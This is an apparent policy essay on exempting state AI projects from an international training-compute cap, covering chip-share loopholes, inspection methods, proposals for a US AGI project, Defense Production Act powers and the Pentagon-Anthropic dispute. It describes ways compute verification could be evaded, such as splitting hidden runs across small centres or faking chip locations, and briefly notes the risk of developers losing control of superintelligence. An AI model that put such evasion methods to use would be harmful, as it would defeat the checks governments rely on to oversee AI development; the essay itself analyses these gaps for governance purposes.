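China is trying to connect data centres that have many owners. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, set up eight national computing hubs, partly to move work to western provinces where power is cheap. Local governments, state telecoms companies and private firms all built data centres, and many had too few customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to sell the surplus capacity, and that China aimed to link public computing power nationwide by 2028. On such a network, a private developer might not choose whose chips it used. A frontier training run would probably still stay in one place, because its chips must exchange data constantly and the centres use incompatible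 types of chip. But smaller jobs could go wherever there was room, so the share of a developer's computing done on state-owned chips would depend partly on how the network assigned jobs.

### Company A's 40%

Suppose the agreement treats a training run as the state's if more than half of its FLOPs take place on government-owned chips. Company A plans 40%, so its run is private and ten times over the cap. The company has at least three ways to change the result (amounts in units of 10^26 FLOP):

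| Plan | Government chips | Other chips | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 6.0 | 40.0% |
| Move part of the run | 5.1 | 4.9 | 51.0% |
| Do less on other chips | 4.0 | 3.9 | 50.6% |
| Do more on government chips | 6.1 | 6.0 | 50.4% |

A company can gain the exemption by moving just over 10% of its run to the government's chips. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that much computing costs about $56 million, but the company would have to pay for it somewhere anyway, so the extra cost is only the difference in price plus some engineering. In the last row, the strangest case, the company gains the exemption by making its run 21% larger. It could fill the extra time on the government's chips with training that barely improves the model.

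The result also depends on whether the rule counts FLOPs or chip-hours. If the government's chips are half as fast as the others, its 40% of the FLOPs takes 57% of the chip-hours, and a rule that counted chip-hours would classify the original plan as a state run. It also matters which government role the rule counts, such as owning the chips or owning the land. If the government leased its cluster, as Oak Ridge leases Lux, the share of training on government-owned chips would be zero, but if both clusters stood on federal land, the share on government land would be 100%.

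Institute B has the same problem. In its planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a private partner's machines would do 60% of the computation. Moving just over 2 × 10^25 FLOP to public machines would give them the majority and reverse the result.

A threshold of 90% would be harder to reach, since Company A would have to move half of its run. But a company could still reach it by renting enough government computing. If it did its whole run on a state-owned supercomputer, it would score 100% even though it was only a paying customer.

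### The last 5%

Now suppose Company A does the first 95% of the training run alone, and a state laboratory does the final 5%, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, on its own chips. The laboratory then publishes the model under its own name.

The laboratory can reasonably claim to be the model's developer. Developers often use the last stages of training to turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or carries out long tasks, so 5% of the compute may account for much more than 5% of the model's usefulness. If a rule defined the developer as whoever finished the model, the laboratory would qualify and the whole run would be exempt, whereas under a majority-of-compute rule the developer would be the company.

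Both rules wrongly treat each model as having a single developer. By the time the laboratory started, Company A had trained a model with 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nine and a half times the cap, and it could keep that checkpoint and finish the model itself. The company developed that first model alone, and developed the second jointly with the laboratory. An agreement should therefore test each stage of training separately, counting all the computation used to produce the weights up to that point, and an exemption for the laboratory's stage should not cover the company's. If the laboratory instead did the first 5% of the training, the company would still need its own exemption once the total passed 10^26 FLOP.

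### What inspectors could measure

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit on training. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to check that none were removed. This could begin immediately if governments allowed access. For new chips, response times to signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where each chip is, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

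A chip count gives an upper limit on how much training could have taken place, but that limit is often too high to be useful. If each chip at Paducah needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a 1.8-gigawatt campus would hold about 900,000 chips, which could reach the cap in about 31 hours even at today's speeds. A cluster of 5,000 chips would need less than eight months. Scher and Thiergart worry that many small centres could jointly carry out one hidden training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

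Power use is easy to measure, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably not be enough to tell training from other work if a government was trying to disguise it. They see more promise in restricting how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips, so that the group can still run finished models but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Another method is for each data centre to keep a register of its jobs. Inspectors rerun parts of a sample of these jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and the inspected centre shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order", and most of the methods in their study need years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, three based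 on devices in or attached to the chips and three on people, such as whistleblowers. It also notes that much of the technology has yet to be built.

These methods could show that a large run took place, and when and where, but not who it was for. Runs for a ministry and a company can use the same chips, electricity and code, and repeating part of a job produces the same numbers whoever ordered it. This hardly matters under an ordinary cap, because any run above the limit is a breach. Under an owner-based exemption, whether such a run is a breach depends on who it was for.

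### Auditing the customer

Inspectors could examine the paperwork as well as the machines. Data centre operators know whom they bill, and a scheduler can record which account ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. The parties could require operators to declare the customer for every large run. Auditors could then compare the contract, invoices and scheduler records with the number of chips, interview the engineers, and check who received a copy of the weights. Enforcing limits on remote access to chips already requires some knowledge of who a data centre's customers are.

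I think this would work fairly well for commercial computing, because a false customer would have to appear consistently in several sets of records, and some of the people who kept them might talk. It would work less well if the government and the company both wanted the exemption, because the ministry could sign the contract and pay the bill itself. Auditors would still have to find out whether the ministry wanted the model or was buying it for the company, and their best clue would be where the weights went.

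Secrecy is a harder problem. A rival could learn from a classified cloud's customer list which agencies were training models, how large the models were and when the work accelerated. Companies would also want to keep this information from competitors. Confidential auditors could help. So could a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a document's text that changes if the text is altered. A government could publish a contract's fingerprint before the training run and show the contract itself only to an arbitrator in a dispute. The arbitrator could use the fingerprint to confirm that the contract was written before the run, but not that it was honest.

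A government could reduce the need for customer records by doing exempt training in separate buildings closed to private customers. Inspectors would then mainly have to check that no company used the machines or took the weights. But the government would have to pay for the whole cluster and leave it idle when it had no work of its own. An arrangement like Lux lets it share that expense.

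## Proposals for a government-led AGI project

A government that trained exempt models in its own closed facilities would be close to running a national AI project. Several American advisers and writers have proposed or predicted such a project, often comparing it to the Manhattan Project. Their plans range from long contracts with private companies to a single project under direct government control. An exemption for state developers would cover some of these projects and could give a government a new reason to start one.

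### What the proposals mean by AGI

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

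These are two different standards. A system that matched ordinary accountants at accounting and ordinary chemists at chemistry might meet the first but not the second. The second is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses that word for a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The commission was still using its 2024 definition in the March 2026 paper *Two Loops*.

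None of these definitions mentions the size of a training run, so a treaty exemption for "AGI projects" would depend on what a developer hoped to make. The American government adds to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Its declaration there that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence is not an announcement of a plan to build superhuman AI.

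### Long contracts and first call on supplies

The commission's 12 members approved their report unanimously in November 2024 and put the AGI programme first among their ten key recommendations. They asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would help a company that needs years of guaranteed income before it can borrow for a data centre. They also asked for a "DX rating", which would move the project's orders ahead of other customers' orders.

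Despite its name, the programme could consist entirely of private companies with large government contracts. Neither measure would make a company part of the state or require the government to buy shares, appoint directors or open a laboratory. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested faster permits for data centres as an example of what a partnership could do.

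Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the commission's proposal "threadbare". The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, named two Chinese programmes aiming to build AGI. One was BAAI, the Beijing institute. Its known models are far below the running example's cap, so its ambition is poor evidence of a state project near the frontier, though secret work could be further along.

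The commission's later recommendations on AI were narrower. In November 2026 it proposed security reviews for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models, and a rule requiring exporters of advanced chips to show that sales to China do not displace American production. Radio Free Asia summarised the year's 30 recommendations without mentioning an AGI project.

### From private companies to a merged project

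Of these proposals, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the state the least control. It would leave AGI to one or more companies that sell shares worldwide, even to rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The host government could still stop dangerous work, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Some shares would carry more votes than others, with illustrative figures of 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. With those figures, an investor with 1% of the shares, all of the top class, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held the bottom class. Bostrom wants votes spread widely, but a government could use the same design to gain control cheaply.

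In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers at a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or join a venture with cloud providers and the government. He called the result "functionally a project of the national security state", although its researchers could still be company employees.

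The SCSP wants several programmes at once, since it thinks AGI depends on more than hardware and the country can afford more than one attempt. One would be a cluster on a military base in the Washington area, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. The precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. The companies in Warp Speed kept their vaccines, but the SCSP's memo does not settle who would own the AI models. It lists nationalisation among the matters that the government still has to clarify.

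*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single project under direct government control but takes no position on whether it should exist. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

The table applies two of the earlier tests to these plans: majority ownership, and state orders or control over the training run.

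| Plan | Who would train the models | Majority ownership | State orders or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Private companies | Private | Private |
| USCC | Companies with long contracts | Private | Depends on the contracts |
| Aschenbrenner | Contractors or a joint venture | Depends on the venture's shares | Probably state |
| SCSP | A military-led cluster, perhaps with company staff | Unclear | State |
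| Hastings-Woodhouse | A government project | State | State |
| Ackerman | Nationalised companies | State | Depends on who ordered the run |

The two tests give different results for the intermediate plans, which include most of the realistic options. Even nationalisation would not satisfy the control test if the company still chose its own training runs.

### Who developed the atomic bomb?

The original Manhattan Project mixed state and private work. The US Army took over the atomic programme in 1942, and General Leslie Groves became its head that September. The Army chose the sites, paid for the plants and owned them, but companies and universities did most of the work under contract.

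The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it took only its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also gave up any patent rights and left Hanford after the war. A subsidiary of Union Carbide, another chemical company, ran the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge for its costs plus a fixed fee.

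The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Groves and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, first planned to make the scientists Army officers. Some of the physicists they wanted objected to military discipline, and the university employed the scientists instead. Most of the national laboratories still use this arrangement.

If an agreement had exempted state developers in 1943, the result would have depended on the rule:

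| Rule for identifying the developer | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever employs most of the staff | DuPont, Union Carbide, the university | Two private, one public |
| The operator, classified by its shares, votes and board | The same three | DuPont and Union Carbide private; the university has no shares, but California's governor appointed most of its board |
| Whoever owns the site and equipment | The federal government | State |
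| Whoever orders or controls the work | The Army | State |
| Whoever sets the scale of the work and takes the product | The Army | State |

A test based on who owned the operators would have classified much of the Manhattan Project as private. The University of California, one of the operators, would probably have counted as a state body, but only because of its ties to California, which were unrelated to the bomb.

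The last rule in the table gives a sensible answer and is close to the criterion that worked best for publicly funded institutes. The rule was easy to apply at Hanford because the Army took all the plutonium and DuPont had no other customer for it. It would be harder to apply to an AI company, which has other customers and can keep a copy of a model it hands over.

Aschenbrenner expects companies to pursue civilian uses once the emergency has passed, and compares them to Boeing, which later used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. Boeing still had to design and build the airliner, whereas a company with a copy of the project's model weights would need little more than permission to sell access to them.

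### Security and a single chain of command

Supporters of a state project worry most about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding from the think tank RAND, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. That is a good argument for help, but the government already protects secrets at private arms makers without owning the companies. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. A company that accepted these measures would be hard to distinguish from a government laboratory.

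He also argues that no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon of all. Gibbons (2026) shares this concern in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. Her comparison also counts against a state project, since a president put in charge of AI would hold both powers.

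A single project could also train larger models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that pooling the country's computing in one organisation would by itself make training runs of a given size possible about a year earlier. With enough money as well, a national project could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Its yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during the Apollo programme.

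Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a lead might use some of it for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. Competing companies would find this hard, because whoever paused could be overtaken. But if the government-led project pauses for as long as it gained by pooling resources, its lead is no bigger than it was before pooling.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal rules for a government-led AGI project. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The staff could also trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run. If a treaty exempted state projects, internal rules like these might be the only limits on the largest runs.

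### War, concentrated power and lost competition

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence using the racers' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. A rival that expected to lose the race would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project finished. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also threaten its own developers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they would have similar power over their fellow citizens.

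Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. To illustrate a trust dilemma with invented values, suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race on both sides at 1, and falling behind at 0. If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. An exemption for state projects would lower *p*, because the rival could race without breaking the agreement.

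They think that governments could verify restraint, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic, because the leading developers earn their money from general-purpose models, and a state project could start with the same models, chips and people.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. It predicts that rival states would sabotage any one country's bid for superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. A remote compound full of chips would be hard to hide from satellites and would invite such attacks. Schmidt's think tank had earlier recommended building a cluster on a military base.

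A secret project would also have few people watching it. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the original Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Bostrom also compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if only they owned a national project, in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership of the national project would be slightly more concentrated. The comparison assumes that influence follows shares, although a government can override shareholders. It still shows that public ownership in one country would not make a project representative of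 the world.

Others fear the loss of competition. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued for several Western AGI projects instead of one. They found a single project's effects on racing and security uncertain but thought it would concentrate far more power. Forethought has also studied an internationally owned project. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer observed that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That is a reason to be suspicious of the present calls, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

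AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes nearly the opposite of a secret national project. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

### No public decision in Washington

The US government does not appear to have publicly decided for or against a state AGI project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the Genesis Mission relies heavily on companies' models.

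In September 2026 the main debate was about slowing AI development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow down, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The accord that company leaders signed with Trump that month was voluntary and left development to private companies. In October, Baird (2026) judged in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role, and proposed a bipartisan commission to work it out. Negotiators might therefore have to define a state project before the United States had one, and their definition could affect what kind of project it built.

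### Nationalising or contracting out

If an agreement exempted state projects from the cap of 10^26 FLOP, a government could avoid the limit by bringing its leading companies into such a project. At the scale Epoch AI considered possible, a single exempt training run would use as much computation as 3,000 private runs at the cap.

How governments would use the exemption depends on how strict the ownership test is. If a defence contract is enough, the companies can stay private, as Aschenbrenner expected, and the exemption is easy to obtain. If the state must hold a majority of shares, votes and board seats, it would have to compensate shareholders and might lose researchers and foreign customers. Many governments would decide against this. Those that went ahead would build the merged, secretive project that critics fear most, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same. A strict test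 would therefore reduce the number of exempt projects, but the remaining ones would be more dangerous.

The exemption gives a government that has not decided on an AGI project another reason to go ahead, and it weakens the opposition. Company A, for example, might normally fight nationalisation but accept it if joining a state project were the only lawful way to do its training run of 10^27 FLOP. Some governments may be determined to build such a project even without the exemption.

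Company A might not have to give up much. It could form a venture with the defence ministry, which would hold 51% of the shares and votes and appoint most of the board. The company would lend its engineers and receive a licence to sell a civilian version of the model. The venture would pass even the strict ownership test, and only a rule about the weights would stop the company from getting the model it wanted.

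That rule would have to continue after the project ended. In 1947 the Army's atomic plants went to a new civilian agency, not to the contractors. If a government instead closed an AI project and returned its models to the companies, the companies would own models far larger than they could lawfully have trained.

If the agreement limited only state projects, as it might if two governments promised each other not to build superintelligence, the incentive would reverse and a government would leave the work to contractors. Under a test based on shares, it could order and pay for everything, as the Army did with DuPont, and still say that it had no project of its own. Institute B could have the role that the University of California had, with a private partner supplying most of the computing.

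The rules of attribution would work better here because a government would again be denying its involvement. They would probably not cover Bostrom's model, because an AGI company would still choose its own training runs even if a government gave it tax breaks, held back its competitors and promised never to take it over.

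## Legal powers to compel private AI developers

A government can direct a private developer's work without nationalising it or starting a project of its own. Many countries have laws that let officials demand goods, services or information from companies, especially in wartime. Such a demand leaves the company's shareholders, directors and staff in place, so a test based on share ownership would classify the developer the same way before and after. Whether the developer has come under state control depends on what officials demand and whether the company can refuse.

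### The Defense Production Act

The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It now has three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the government compel companies, Title III lets it use loans, purchases and subsidies to help them expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

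Under Title I, the government can issue a priority order, which a company must fill before its other customers' orders. The DX rating that the US-China commission wanted for its AGI programme is the highest grade of such an order. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that an AI developer would have to serve the government's requests first, with the same model that everyone else uses. Agencies regularly issue priority orders, including for software. These orders do not directly affect what a company trains.

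Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. Some agencies, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think this power covers products the company does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, objects that Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

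Allocation, the broadest power, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but has otherwise barely used the power. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

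An allocation order could reserve a private cluster for a public body. If the government ordered Institute B's partner to supply the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP it had promised, the partner could no longer choose whether to supply it. The order would not show who had decided on the training run or who would get the weights.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act includes a power to demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. President Trump later rescinded the order. Similar reports would help the parties to a treaty check compliance with a cap. They are weak evidence that a state controls a developer, though, because an official can read about a training run without directing it.

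### An expiry date and a Supreme Court limit

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since extended them for a few months at a time. A stopgap spending act that became law in early September extends them until 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A few provisions are permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes, but the powers of compulsion are not.

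A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might restrain presidents less than it seems to, since they declare national emergencies fairly often.

The Supreme Court set an outer limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared a strike would cut off supplies to the troops in Korea. The Court ruled against him six to three because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. The DPA then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government had considered the procedure too slow. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

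Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual guide, and it holds that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A priority order for an AI model already on sale is in the first category. A president who seized a developer's data centre and ordered its engineers to start training would need authority from a statute other than the DPA, which no longer provides it.

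### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, on terms that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

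The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein wrote about two things the Pentagon might demand. One was the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the allocation power lets it set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the question was open, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

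The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions learned in training. Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts are sceptical when an agency claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The FBI had relied on a vaguer law, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. Forced retraining might also violate the developer's right to free speech, if its decisions about training count as expression.

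A training exemption would treat the two demands differently. If the government only changes the terms on which it uses a finished model, the training run remains the company's. If it orders retraining, the retraining could count as the state's, but the original run would not. The government's legal position is stronger when it changes the terms of use, which gives it less influence over training.

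Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Trump invoked the Act in June, but for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

### The supply-chain designation in court

The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, but it used procurement law instead. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label fitted badly with the earlier threat, because the DPA is for products the country needs, while the designation is for products that endanger it.

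The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's wider ban in late March while the case continued. She said the Pentagon's records showed that it had acted because of the company's "hostile manner through the press", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

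The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered this "a relatively contained risk" to one company. It weighed that risk against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

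Both sides argued their case at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer said that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful military uses, and that its software might contain restrictions the military did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess operations. He said the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude if it was unsuitable. Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation in early June.

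The two courts then reached opposite results. In August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

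In October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

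Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and sued over the consequences, so it is a poor example of state control. It lost business but kept its terms, and nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon decided anything about how Anthropic trained Claude. The effect on other developers is harder to judge, because several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by the time of the ultimatum, and outsiders cannot tell whether they felt threatened or had no objection.

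### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeal ruling, company leaders and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

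These steps affect how the companies supervise their work, but they do not let the government order a training run or choose its size. The commitments may be less voluntary than the name implies, since the government requested them, is a large customer, and has shown that it will punish a supplier. Even so, if an exemption treated this kind of influence as control, most of the leading American developers could have counted as state bodies once they signed the commitments.

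### Two Chinese laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual evidence that Chinese companies must do what the state asks. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need, and Article 12 lets them commission work from outside organisations. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must later return. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. But Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and protect the rights of individuals and organisations.

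Lawyers disagree about how far China's National Intelligence Law reaches. Murray Scot Tanner, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law: From Defense to Offense* (2017), read it as creating a positive duty to help with intelligence gathering. In 2018 lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei told the American communications regulator that the law did not let agencies force manufacturers to plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that a company's legal right to refuse meant little if no court would enforce it against the security services. Jeremy Daum took a middle position in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), arguing that people read too much into the text but that the state's power did not really come from it.

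The law's wording seems better suited to obtaining things that already exist, such as data or a copy of a model's weights, than to ordering a frontier training run. An agency could describe months of training as "necessary" assistance, and the law sets no explicit upper limit. But the agency could also commission the model under Article 12, and that commission would be much better evidence of state direction than the general duty in Article 7.

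The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, but only once the standing committee of China's legislature has decided on a general or partial mobilisation because of a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. If state reserves then fall short, the authorities can requisition civilian resources, which the law defines as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. That plainly covers a data centre and its chips, but it is less clear whether it covers model weights. The government must return what it has used and compensate the owner for direct losses, so a company whose resources are requisitioned remains private.

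China has not ordered a mobilisation under this law. On paper, the law's powers resemble those in the DPA, but the two countries differ more in what happens when a company objects. Anthropic won one of its two cases, whereas no Chinese developer is known to have challenged an intelligence agency's demand in court. This makes refusal less likely in China, but it doesn't show that the state has made any particular demand.

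### An order halfway through a training run

Suppose Company A is subject to a law like the DPA and trains its model on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 116 days:

- **Day 1:** Company A starts the run for its own customers.
- **Day 12:** The run passes the cap of 10^26 FLOP.
- **Day 58:** With half of the training done, the defence ministry issues a priority order for the finished model.
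- **Day 116:** The run ends, and the ministry gets the model before anyone else.

An ordinary priority order should not change anything, because it only puts the ministry first in the queue. Suppose, however, that this one also requires the company to complete the run at its planned size, and that the treaty accepts this as state control. The run's status then depends on when the treaty looks at it:

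| Time of classification | Company A's run | What a government could do with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Private | Issue an order the day before a run and cancel it the day after |
| At the end | State | Let private runs go over the cap, then issue orders for the good ones |
| Throughout | Private | Keep an undemanding order in force from the first day to the last |

Classifying the run at the start lets inspectors call it a breach on day 12, but this rule is harsh in a real emergency. If a war broke out on day 58 and the ministry took over the company's work, it could lawfully continue only by discarding the model and starting again, which few governments would do.

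If the treaty applies its test only when a training run ends, inspectors who find the run on day 12 must wait 104 days to learn whether it is a breach. During that time, the ministry can watch the model improve before deciding whether to claim it. This is nearly as bad as letting a state adopt a run after it has ended.

Requiring state control throughout a training run is the hardest rule to exploit, but the run would lose its exemption if that control ended. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a company that opposed a DPA order to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which a court can do within days. If a court suspended the order on day 90 of an exempt run, training would already have used about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the model would become unlawful. The ministry could also threaten to cancel the order whenever the company displeased it, so the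 exemption would give the government more power over the company than the order alone did.

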